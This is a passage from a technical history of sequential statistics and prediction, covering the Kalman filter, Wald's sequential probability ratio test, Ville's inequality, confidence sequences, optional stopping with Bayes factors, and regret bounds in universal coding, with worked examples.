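So far $\theta$ has been constant, and the gain shrinks toward zero. In the table's example, the gain for observation number $n$ is $1/(n + 0.25)$, so after a thousand observations new data barely move the mean. This is correct when $\theta$ is constant, but if $\theta$ were the position of a moving robot, the estimate would lag far behind it.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published a solution in 1960. In its simplest version the parameter follows a *random walk*: between observations it moves by a random normal amount with mean 0 and variance $q$. The forecaster does not know which way it moved, so the mean stays the same and the variance grows. Each round now has an additional step before the forecast:

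$$v \leftarrow v + q .$$

The other formulas stay the same, with the larger $v$ used in the predictive variance and the gain. In the earlier example, with $q = 1$ and the drift starting after the first observation, the belief $N(1.6, 0.8)$ widens to $N(1.6, 1.8)$. The predictive distribution is then $N(1.6, 2.8)$, and the gain is 0.643 instead of 0.444. After the observation of 1, the posterior is $N(1.214, 0.643)$, compared with $N(1.333, 0.444)$ for a constant parameter. The drift therefore leaves the mean closer to the latest observation and the forecaster less certain.

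The order of the data now matters. If the 1 comes before the 2, the final mean is 1.571. This is consistent with Bayes's rule because the target is the current value of $\theta$, and the latest observation is more informative about it than earlier ones.

The gain also no longer shrinks toward zero. With $q = r = 1$ it settles at 0.618. The new mean is then 0.382 times the old mean plus 0.618 times the new observation, so the weights on past observations, starting with the latest, are 0.618, 0.236, 0.090 and so on. This is exponential smoothing again, but now the weights follow from the drift model and each forecast has a variance.

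The full *Kalman filter* tracks several quantities at once, such as position and velocity, and allows them to change in known ways as well as at random. Let $F$ be the matrix that moves the state forward one step, $Q$ the covariance of the random changes, $H$ the matrix that turns the state into what the sensors measure, and $R$ the covariance of the sensor noise. If the last posterior had mean $m$ and covariance $P$, the filter first computes

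$$m^- = Fm, \qquad P^- = FPF^\top + Q .$$

The predictive distribution of the measurement is then $N(Hm^-, S)$, where $S = HP^-H^\top + R$. When $y$ arrives, the gain and the new posterior are

$$K = P^-H^\top S^{-1}, \qquad m' = m^- + K(y - Hm^-), \qquad P' = (I - KH)P^- .$$

Recursive least squares is the special case in which the state never changes ($F = I$ and $Q = 0$) and $H$ is the row of inputs $x_t^\top$. The exact update requires both the motion and the measurement to be linear. If either is not, engineers often use the extended Kalman filter, which relies on linear approximations.

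The variances in these formulas do not depend on the observations, so one can compute every gain before the stream begins, which is convenient on a small computer. But this also means that a very large forecast error does not increase the filter's variance, and the filter continues to correct at its usual rate after an abrupt change.

The filter also needs a value for $q$, and comparing log losses can help choose one. In the example, the log loss on the second observation is 1.313 nats if the parameter is constant and 1.498 nats if it drifts with $q = 1$, so the data slightly favor no drift. If that observation had been 6 instead of 1, the losses would have been 6.591 and 4.891 nats, favoring drift by 1.7 nats.

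## Testing while data arrive, 1939–1970

If one model leads another by 1.7 nats in log loss, it assigned the data $e^{1.7}$, or about 5.5, times the probability that the other did. An experimenter who watches such a lead grow will want to stop as soon as it is convincing. But the usual statistical tests of the early 20th century assumed a sample size fixed in advance, so their stated error rates are wrong for anyone who keeps looking at the data and may stop early.

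### What repeated looks do to a test

Suppose two medical treatments work equally well. Researchers compare them at regular intervals, each time with a test that has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and they stop at the first significant result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance that they end up announcing a difference, for normally distributed responses:

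| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

The last column follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of $n$ independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1 is usually about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, but it keeps returning to values near $\sqrt{2n \log\log n}$. A 5% test rejects when the sum is more than $1.96\sqrt{n}$ from zero. The factor $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so a researcher who keeps adding data and testing is certain to get a significant result eventually, even from pure noise.

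In 1940, William Feller noticed that researchers studying extrasensory perception kept collecting data until their results were significant, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). Francis Anscombe later called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Such warnings had little effect. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

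Researchers who fix the number of looks at the data in advance can make each test stricter to limit the overall false-positive rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated in 1974 that testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks keeps the overall rate at 5%. Guidelines for medical trials still warn about unadjusted looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) gives an error rate of about 19% for five such looks, but that is Pocock's figure for ten.

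### Wald's test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald worked on this problem in a group at Columbia University that advised the US military. Inspectors already had schemes in which they took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Wald's method let them decide after each item whether to test another. It first appeared in a restricted report in 1943, according to *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985* (Lai, 2009). Wald made it public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

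The *sequential probability ratio test* chooses between two fully specified hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$. The experimenter sets the acceptable error rate at $\alpha$ when $H_0$ is true and at $\beta$ when $H_1$ is true.

1. Set an upper threshold $B = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and a lower threshold $A = \beta/(1-\alpha)$. If both error rates are 5%, these are 19 and 1/19.
2. Start with the ratio $L_0 = 1$. After each observation $x$, multiply it by $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, the probability of $x$ under $H_1$ divided by its probability under $H_0$.
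3. Choose $H_1$ if the ratio is at least $B$, and $H_0$ if it is at most $A$. Otherwise take another observation.

Let $H_0$ be a fair coin and $H_1$ a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Each head multiplies the ratio by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$, and each tail by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Nine heads in a row would be enough to choose the biased coin, and six tails in a row to choose the fair one. Here is a stream with tails on the third and seventh tosses and heads on all the others:

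| Tosses | Heads | Tails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 5.31 |
| 13 | 11 | 2 | 14.58 |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | 20.41 |

The experimenter stops after 14 tosses and chooses the biased coin. By then, the total log loss of the forecaster who always says 0.7 is more than $\ln 19 = 2.94$ nats lower than that of the one who always says 0.5.

Every stream that ends with a choice of $H_1$ is at least $B$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, so the total probability of these streams is also at least $B$ times as large under $H_1$. That total is $1-\beta$ under $H_1$ and $\alpha$ under $H_0$, which gives $\alpha \le (1-\beta)/B$. The same argument at the other threshold gives $\beta \le (1-\alpha)A$. Wald set the thresholds by treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for $A$ and $B$.

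They are only approximately equal because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. With the 0.7 coin, the ratio is between 19 and 26.6 whenever the experimenter chooses $H_1$, so the true error rate for a fair coin is between 3.6% and 5.3%. Sometimes the ratio lands exactly on a threshold. MIT's *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) works out the case where each observation multiplies the ratio by $t$ or $1/t$. For the two-bias coin from the first section, $t = 4$. If the thresholds are 16 and 1/16, the experimenter stops when heads or tails leads by two, and each error rate is exactly 1/17.

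Wald also found the average length of the test. The expected final value of $\ln L_n$ equals the expected number of observations times the average change per observation. For a coin with bias 0.7, the average gain is 0.082 nats per toss, and the test takes about 32 tosses. For a fair coin it takes about 30. These figures ignore the jumps, which add a few tosses. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 62 tosses.

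### The same test as Bayesian updating

Bayes's rule uses the same ratio:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{P(H_0 \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times L_n .$$

Wald's test is therefore Bayesian updating with a rule for when to stop. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a ratio of 19 corresponds to a posterior probability of 95% for the biased coin. Someone who gave the biased coin a 10% chance beforehand would reach only 68% and might want to continue. Wald chose his thresholds to control error rates, which doesn't require a prior.

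The proof of the test's best-known property does use priors. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, show that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis, even if it needs more under the other.

Their proof assigns a fixed loss to each observation, a penalty to a wrong choice, and a prior probability to each hypothesis. The strategy with the lowest expected loss is then to stop when the posterior odds leave a certain range, which is Wald's test. No test with the same error rates can need fewer observations on average, because its expected loss would be lower still. The argument works for any prior probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the result holds under each hypothesis separately.

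The theorem concerns only the two hypotheses being compared. If the test compares biases of 0.5 and 0.7 but the coin's bias is 0.6, the test takes about 50 tosses on average, and the experimenter then chooses one of the two wrong values.

### An unknown alternative

Few people who suspect a coin know that its bias is 0.7. The Bayesian solution is to replace the likelihood under $H_1$ with the marginal likelihood:

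$$M_n = \frac{Z_n}{p_0(x_1,\ldots,x_n)} .$$

This ratio of marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. The null hypothesis here is a single distribution, so it has no parameter to average over. With a uniform prior on the bias and a fair coin as the null, $s$ heads and $f$ tails give

$$M_n = 2^n\,\frac{s!\,f!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The French mathematician Jean Ville was already using this formula in the 1930s for a gambler's winnings. Richard von Mises had proposed that a sequence is random if nobody can change the frequency of heads by choosing which tosses to count. Ville found sequences that pass this test but approach the right frequency from one side only, which almost never happens by chance. He therefore let the gambler vary the stakes as well as choose the tosses. In his *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, published in English in 2009, Ville credits the idea to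 Laplace's observation that one can profit from a biased coin without knowing which side it favors.

The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and divides all of it between heads and tails before each toss, at even odds. The share on heads is the forecast from the rule of succession. On the first toss the two halves cancel out. After one head, 2/3 of the money is on heads, so a second head turns 1 unit into 4/3. A run of $n$ heads gives $2^n/(n+1)$:

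| Heads in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_n$ | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.2 | 5.33 | 9.14 | 16 | 28.4 |

The ratio first passes 20 after eight heads. The 0.7 forecaster needs nine, because they never raise their estimate of the coin's bias. On the earlier stream of 12 heads and 2 tails, however, $M_{14}$ is only 12, against 20.4 for the 0.7 forecaster, who started with nearly the right bias.

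If the coin is fair, the gambler can expect neither to gain nor to lose. In each round, $M_{n-1}$ is multiplied by the Bayesian forecast for the outcome, $p_n(x)$, divided by the null's probability for it. Averaging over outcomes drawn from the null gives

$$E_0[M_n \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1}] = M_{n-1}\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_n(x)}{p_0(x)} = M_{n-1}\sum_x p_n(x) = M_{n-1}.$$

So $M_n$ is a *test martingale*, meaning that it starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value that stays at 1 if the null is true. The proof requires only that the forecaster chooses $p_n$ before seeing $x_n$ and that the probabilities it assigns sum to one. A plug-in predictor also meets these conditions, but its estimates need smoothing. Otherwise it could assign tails a probability of zero, and a single tail would then reduce $M_n$ to 0.

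*Ville's inequality* limits how often a test martingale gets large by luck. For any $c \geq 1$,

$$P_0(M_n \ge c \ \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

Wald's argument also proves Ville's inequality, which says that under the null, $M_n$ ever reaches $c$ with probability at most $1/c$. If each stream is stopped when $M_n$ first reaches $c$, the Bayesian forecaster has given every stopped stream at least $c$ times its probability under the null. The forecaster's probabilities for all the stopped streams add up to at most 1, so their null probabilities add up to at most $1/c$. Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*, note that Joseph Doob read Ville's thesis, saw the importance of martingales and credited Ville with the inequality.

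An experimenter who rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin when $M_n$ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it wrongly, even when checking after every toss forever. But this rule requires stronger evidence at any given toss than the ordinary 5% test does. At toss 100, the ordinary test rejects at 60 heads (by the normal approximation), while $M_{100}$ reaches 20 only at 66 heads.

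### Confidence sequences

In the 1960s Herbert Robbins and his colleagues at Columbia built on these inequalities. They studied tests with no lower threshold, which stop only when there is enough evidence against the null. Under suitable conditions, such a test is certain to reject a false null eventually and has only a small chance of rejecting a true one. Jerzy Neyman called this "a remarkable achievement", though few experiments can go on indefinitely.

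Testing every possible parameter value in this way gives a set of values that the data have not yet ruled out. For a coin, let $M_n(\theta)$ be the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood under bias $\theta$. After $n$ tosses, the set is

$$C_n = \{\theta : M_n(\theta) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true bias is ever left out is at most $\alpha$. A *confidence sequence* is a series of sets that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all contain the true value. After eight heads and no tails, the 95% set runs from 0.523 to 1. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it runs from 0.441 to 0.746. The ordinary 95% interval for those 100 tosses would be 0.504 to 0.696, but its guarantee applies only if the experimenter had planned to stop at 100.

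Donald Darling and Robbins introduced the term in 1967, with a construction that did not yet use a prior. Take normal observations with variance 1 and true mean 0, and let $S_n$ be their sum. The likelihood ratio for an alternative mean $\delta > 0$ is $\exp(\delta S_n - n\delta^2/2)$. It stays below $c$ forever with probability at least $1 - 1/c$, and when it does,

$$S_n < \frac{\ln c}{\delta} + \frac{n\delta}{2}\quad\text{for all } n.$$

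This boundary is a straight line, close to the typical size of the sum around $n = 2\ln c/\delta^2$ and much too high before and after. Darling and Robbins therefore divided time into blocks and chose a different $\delta$ and $c$ for each, keeping the sum of the $1/c$ terms below the error probability they would accept. The pieces form a boundary that grows like $\sqrt{2n\log\log n}$, as slowly as the law of the iterated logarithm allows. Applying it on both sides to the observations minus a candidate mean gives an interval for the mean at every $n$.

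The following year Robbins and David Siegmund replaced the blocks with an average over $\delta$, which Lai calls a much simpler construction. The average is a marginal likelihood, and the weights play the part of a prior. For normal data with variance 1, if the weights are a standard normal distribution centered on each mean under test, the sets are

$$\bar{x}_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n^2}\left(2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln(n+1)\right)} .$$

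At $n = 100$ and 95% confidence, this interval is $\pm 0.327$, compared with $\pm 0.196$ for the ordinary interval. The term $\ln(n+1)$ makes it shrink slightly more slowly than Darling and Robbins's interval, but Robbins and Siegmund found weights that give the faster rate.

Who had the idea first is less clear than the name suggests. In *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*, Paulson (1969) finds sequences of this kind in chapter 10 of Wald's 1947 book. Paulson had also used them himself before Darling and Robbins did.

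Protection against every stopping rule requires coverage at all times, even though an experimenter stops only once, because one possible rule is to stop the first time the interval misses the true value. Ramdas (2018) gives this argument in *Confidence sequences* and reports that, for one mixture method, the intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

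### Does the stopping rule matter?

Many Bayesians hold that the rule for stopping an experiment does not affect what can be inferred from its data. In 1963 Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote that one may collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace the idea to George Barnard in the 1940s and give a short proof. If the decision to stop depends only on the data so far, its probability given those data is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of Bayes's rule. Two experimenters who start with the same prior and see the same 12 heads in 14 tosses therefore reach the same posterior, even if one planned 14 tosses and the other stopped because the likelihood ratio had passed 19. A frequentist, who judges a method by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, treats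 these as different experiments with different error rates.

The frequentist objection is hard to dismiss when the data are normal with variance 1 and the prior on the mean is nearly flat. The 95% posterior interval is then roughly $\bar{x}_n \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$. If the true mean is 0 and the experimenter keeps sampling until this interval excludes 0, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that this will eventually happen with probability 1. The Bayesian can reply that the prior gave zero probability to a mean of exactly 0. If the mean is drawn from that prior, the interval contains it 95% of the time under any stopping rule.

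An experimenter who thinks the mean may well be exactly 0 should use a prior that puts a lump of probability on 0 and spreads the rest over other values. The posterior odds against 0 are then the prior odds times $M_n$. If the odds start even, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of their ever reaching 20 to 1 against a true null is at most 5%. This bound holds for any prior on the alternative that is fixed in advance, although a poor one makes a real effect harder to detect.

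The odds themselves require more of the prior. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated experiments, half with a mean of 0 and half with a mean drawn from a standard normal distribution. He stopped each one at 10-to-1 odds either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two kinds appeared in about that ratio. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that this must happen, because every stream with a Bayes factor of $c$ is $c$ times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and the same is therefore true of all such streams combined.

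But Rouder drew the means from the same prior that he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, point out that most priors in practice are defaults that nobody fully believes. Suppose every biased coin lands heads with probability 0.55. Eight heads in a row are then 2.1 times as probable from a biased coin as from a fair one, whereas the uniform prior gives a ratio of 28.4. The gap would be the same if the eight tosses had been planned in advance, but a stopping rule affects which streams the experimenter reports. Some default priors also depend on the sample size or other features of the design. With these, changing the stopping point changes the prior, so the stopping rule no longer cancels out.

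*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) goes further and argues that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if researchers report Bayes factors instead of p-values. As a claim about error rates, this is too broad when the null contains more than one distribution. The denominator of the Bayes factor is then also an average over a prior, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms only on average over that prior.

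For example, let the null be that a coin's bias is at most ½ and the alternative that it is more than ½, with a uniform prior on each side. Four heads in a row give a Bayes factor of 31. A fair coin, which satisfies the null, lands heads on its first four tosses with probability 1/16, already more than the 5% maximum one might expect from a threshold of 20. If the experimenter keeps tossing a fair coin, the Bayes factor is certain to exceed 20 eventually. Avoiding this requires a bound on the probability of error that holds for every distribution in the null. Statisticians later obtained such bounds with *e-processes*, a generalization of test martingales.

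The limit on false alarms can hold even when a prior is improper. In the common test of whether a normal mean is 0, the unknown standard deviation $\sigma$ appears in both hypotheses, and its usual prior, proportional to $1/\sigma$, is improper. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the limit still holds for every value of $\sigma$, provided that the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement. Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 meets this condition, but stopping when the sum of the squared observations reaches 20 does not, because that sum changes with the units.

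## Prediction as coding and as a test of models, 1981–1998

The gambler's winnings in Ville's game and the size of a compressed file both depend on how much probability the forecaster gave to the stream. Data compression engineers therefore wanted to know how much a forecaster loses by having to learn the parameter along the way, and by the 1990s they had a precise answer. Over the same years, Dawid and other statisticians used accumulated forecast scores to judge models.

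### Log loss as a code length

A compressor replaces each possible stream with a string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the reader can always tell where one ends. Short strings are scarce, because choosing the string 0 rules out every other string that starts with 0. By *Kraft's inequality*, strings of lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ldots$ can form such a code exactly when

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1 .$$

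A codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up $2^{-\ell}$ of a total of 1, as a probability would. A code that encodes a stream in $\ell$ bits therefore corresponds to a forecaster who gives that stream probability $2^{-\ell}$. A forecaster who gives a stream probability $Q$ can encode it in $\log_2(1/Q)$ bits, rounded up. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, call $\log_2(1/Q)$ the ideal code length. It is also the forecaster's total log loss, so the bits per byte in OpenAI's contest measure compressed file size.

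Two practical problems remain. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a head has a log loss of only 0.15 bits, but a code that handles tosses one by one spends at least a whole bit on each. A code for whole streams avoids this waste, but for 1,000 tosses it would need a table of $2^{1000}$ strings. *Arithmetic coding* solves both problems with nothing more than one-step forecasts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Universal compression* (2016) describes the method:

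1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Before each observation, divide the current interval in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Keep the part that belongs to the outcome that occurs.
3. At the end, write down the shortest string of binary digits for which every number starting with those digits lies in the final interval.

Take heads, heads, tails, heads, or 1, 1, 0, 1, with forecasts from Laplace's rule of succession. Tails always gets the lower part of the interval:

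| Outcome | Forecast probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.667 to 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.667 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 0.7 to 0.75 |

The width of the last interval is the product of the forecasts, 1/20. Numbers whose binary digits start 0.10111 run from 0.71875 to 0.75, so the file is 10111. To decode it, a second computer runs the same forecaster. The number is above ½, so the first toss was heads. The decoder can then compute the second forecast and use it to divide the interval again. Dawid's "no peeping" rule is a practical necessity here because the decoder could not reproduce a forecast that used the next observation.

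The file is always less than two bits longer than the total log loss. In the example, the file is five bits long and the loss is 4.32 bits. The four tosses would take only four bits uncompressed, but the method saves space on longer streams. For 1,000 tosses with 750 heads, the loss under Laplace's rule is about 816 bits.

### The add-half rule

Krichevsky and Trofimov (1981), in *The performance of universal encoding*, surveyed codes that work without knowledge of the source and found the price of this "acceptably small". The *add-half rule*, which bears their names, is the smoothed forecast (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1) from the first section. Its prior, Beta(½, ½), has density $1/\big(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}\big)$, which is higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle. On the same four tosses, the add-half rule, Laplace's rule and the best fixed bias in hindsight, 3/4, compare as follows:

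| Forecaster | Probabilities of 1, 1, 0, 1 | Product | Loss (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5 | 0.050 | 4.322 | 1.077 |
| Add-half | 1/2, 3/4, 1/6, 5/8 | 0.039 | 4.678 | 1.433 |
| Bias 3/4 | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.105 | 3.245 | 0 |

In nats, the regrets are 0.746 and 0.993. The add-half rule does worse here because it raises its probability of heads further after two heads and so incurs a larger loss on the tail. It does better on lopsided streams. After 1,000 heads in a row, its regret is 5.81 bits, compared with $\log_2 1001 = 9.97$ bits for Laplace's rule. With 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule again has the lower regret, but by less than half a bit (4.87 against 5.31).

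### What each unknown parameter costs

Apart from Laplace's rule on the run of heads, these regrets for 1,000 tosses are all close to 5 bits, or half of $\log_2 1000$. To see why, write $\hat\theta$ for the best parameter value in hindsight and $w$ for the prior density. Near its peak, the log likelihood of $n$ observations is approximately a parabola:

$$\ln p(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid \theta) \approx \ln p(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{n I(\hat\theta)}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^2 .$$

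Here $I$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how well a single observation separates neighboring parameter values. For a coin it is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. The likelihood itself is then a bell curve with a width of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. For large $n$ the curve is so narrow that the prior density hardly changes across it, and the marginal likelihood is simply the height of the curve times the prior density times $\sqrt{2\pi/(nI)}$:

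$$Z_n \approx p(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid \hat\theta)\; w(\hat\theta)\, \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n I(\hat\theta)}} .$$

This is a *Laplace approximation*. With $d$ parameters there is a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi/n}$ for each, and $I$ becomes a matrix. Taking logarithms gives the regret,

$$R_n \approx \frac d2 \ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12 \ln\det I(\hat\theta) - \ln w(\hat\theta) .$$

For 750 heads in 1,000 tosses and a uniform prior, the terms 2.535, 0.837 and 0 add up to 3.372 nats, or the 4.87 bits above. As Grünwald and Roos explain, the formula holds for the usual exponential families, with similar results for linear regression, as long as $\hat\theta$ stays away from the edge of the parameter space.

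The leading term is $(d/2)\ln n$ because only parameter values within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best one predict the stream well, and in $d$ dimensions the prior weight on that neighborhood shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$. The same term appears in Jorma Rissanen's original *minimum description length* method of 1978, which chooses the model that gives the shortest file. The file contains the parameter values followed by the data encoded with them. A precision of about $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, so each parameter takes up about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. Quadrupling the length of the stream adds one bit per parameter.

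In 1984 Rissanen proved that for nearly all parameter values, any forecaster's expected extra loss is at least $(d/2)\ln n$, up to a factor as close to 1 as one likes. The exceptions are values that the forecaster happens to guess. Someone who always forecasts 0.75, for example, has no extra loss if the bias is 0.75, but an extra loss that grows in proportion to $n$ if it is anything else. Smoothed plug-in predictors also have an average extra loss of $(d/2)\ln n$, though not in general if the model is wrong.

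### Regret and expected redundancy

Rissanen's bound concerns *redundancy*, the expected extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true source. Regret compares the forecaster with the best value in hindsight on one particular stream, and nobody needs to assume that the stream came from a source in the model. If it did, the best value in hindsight still fits at least as well as the true value, because it adapts to the accidents of the data. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, show that for observations with finitely many possible values, this advantage averages $d/2$ nats in the limit. Redundancy is therefore smaller than average regret by the same amount. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron's formula of 1990 for the redundancy of a Bayesian forecaster is

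$$\frac d2 \ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac12 \ln\det I(\theta) - \ln w(\theta) + o(1),$$

where $\theta$ is now the true value and the last term vanishes as $n$ grows. For a coin with bias 0.75, a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses, it gives 2.87 nats.

The prior appears only in $-\ln w(\theta)$. Halving its density at the true value adds one bit to the total loss, however long the stream. Merhav and Feder conclude that one may as well choose a prior that makes the calculations easy, such as a conjugate one. This is reasonable for a long stream and a few parameters, but on a short stream a constant of several nats can still determine which of two models scores better.

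Robert Gallager, and others independently, showed that the smallest redundancy a forecaster can guarantee for every source in a model equals the *capacity* of a noisy channel. The parameter is the channel's message, and the stream is the noisy signal that carries it. The capacity is the most information that the stream can carry about the parameter under any prior. For the two-bias coin, this is at most one bit, because the parameter has only two possible values. For a coin with any bias, it grows like $\tfrac12\log_2 n$.

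The forecaster who achieves this guarantee is always Bayesian. For any forecaster, there is a single Bayesian forecaster whose redundancy is at least as low under every parameter value. The prior that gives the best guarantee is awkward, though, because for a coin and a fixed $n$ it puts all its weight on a finite number of biases, which change with $n$.

### Jeffreys' prior

As $n$ grows, these awkward priors approach a smooth one that Harold Jeffreys had proposed for other reasons. *Jeffreys' prior* has a density proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$. With this prior, the last two terms of the regret formula add up to a constant, so the forecaster's regret is the same wherever the best parameter value lies, except near the edges of the parameter space. For a coin, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½, ½), and its forecasts follow the add-half rule.

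Jeffreys wanted a prior that does not depend on how one writes the parameter. If one person works with $\theta$ and another with $\theta^2$, both get the same forecasts, which meets Fisher's objection to the uniform prior. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* attributes this to the prior being uniform over the distributions that data can distinguish. In 1,000 tosses of a coin, biases of 0.001 and 0.011 produce about 1 and 11 heads, which are easy to tell apart. Biases of 0.50 and 0.51 produce about 500 and 510, a difference smaller than the usual random variation. A prior uniform over distinguishable distributions must therefore put more weight on biases near 0 and 1.

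The bell-curve approximation is inaccurate when the share of heads is very close to 0 or 1. For a long run of heads, the add-half rule's regret is about 0.5 bits higher than for a more balanced sequence. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the rule therefore falls slightly short of the best guarantee, and that a small adjustment to the prior near 0 and 1 fixes this.

For some models, including the normal mean and the Poisson model of counts, Jeffreys' prior has infinite total weight. A common remedy is to update on the first observation, which gives a proper posterior for these models, and score only the remaining observations.

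### Shtarkov's code

In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov solved the corresponding problem for single streams: which forecaster has the smallest regret on the worst possible stream? His starting point is the probability that each stream has under its own best parameter value. These cannot serve as forecasts, because they add up to too much. Over the 16 possible streams of four tosses, the sum is $C = 3.22$, and a code with the matching lengths would violate Kraft's inequality. Shtarkov divided every one of them by $C$:

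$$q(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \frac{\max_\theta p(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid \theta)}{C} .$$

The regret is then $\log C$ on every stream. Nobody can guarantee less, because a forecaster who gives one stream more probability than Shtarkov does must give another stream less. For four tosses, the regrets in bits are:

| Number of heads | Laplace's rule | Add-half | Shtarkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
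| 1 or 3 | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.42 | 1.69 |

Shtarkov's code does worst of the three on the 14 streams, out of 16, that contain both heads and tails. It is the best choice only if the worst case is all that matters.

It is also hard to use one observation at a time, because its forecasts depend on when the stream will end. After one head, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a second head if the stream has two tosses, and 0.791 if it has four. For longer streams, computing a forecast directly from the definition requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

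Barron, Roos and Watanabe give a shortcut for computing Shtarkov's code in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*. When the observations have finitely many possible values, a weighted sum over a limited number of parameter values reproduces the code exactly, but some of the weights may be negative. In one of their examples, there are three outcomes and the model contains only the distributions (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The best fit to each outcome gives it probability ½, so Shtarkov's code gives each outcome ⅓. The only weights that produce this are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. A prior cannot have negative weights, so Bayesian updating with this model cannot produce Shtarkov's forecasts.

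For a normal mean that can take any value, $C$ is infinite and the code does not exist. Grünwald and Roos describe a version that first multiplies each likelihood by a chosen function of the parameter. This makes the sum finite but brings back a choice much like choosing a prior. *Extendable MDL* (2013) argues for Jeffreys' prior instead. Statisticians normally regard it as second best to Shtarkov's code, but it is optimal if forecasts must be able to continue without a fixed end.

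All these results concern the total over a whole stream. Krichevskiy (1998), in *Laplace's law of succession and universal encoding*, showed that if only the forecast after $n$ observations counts, the best constant to add is about 0.50922 instead of ½.

### Dawid's prequential approach

Dawid's 1984 paper made prediction a way to judge statistical methods in general. One turns a method into a *forecasting system* and assesses its successive forecasts. The system can be a single probability model, a statistical model that supplies plug-in or Bayesian forecasts, or a collection of models from which the forecaster always uses the one that has done best so far. A meteorologist who issues a chance of rain every morning without any explicit rule also counts as a forecasting system.

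Dawid's *prequential principle* is that a forecasting system should be judged only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Forecasts it would have issued for other streams are irrelevant. In *Prequential probability* (1999), Dawid and Vovk describe a check that violates this principle by comparing the outcomes with the probabilities the forecaster would have given before seeing any data. Under Laplace's rule, the initial probability of heads is ½ for every toss, including the 500th. If 750 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the rule fails this check, although its actual forecasts were soon close to 0.75. Another system with different initial probabilities could have issued exactly the same forecasts on this stream, but the check would give it a different result.

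A check that satisfies the principle is *calibration*, the requirement that the average forecast probability approach the observed frequency:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - p_i) \to 0 ,$$

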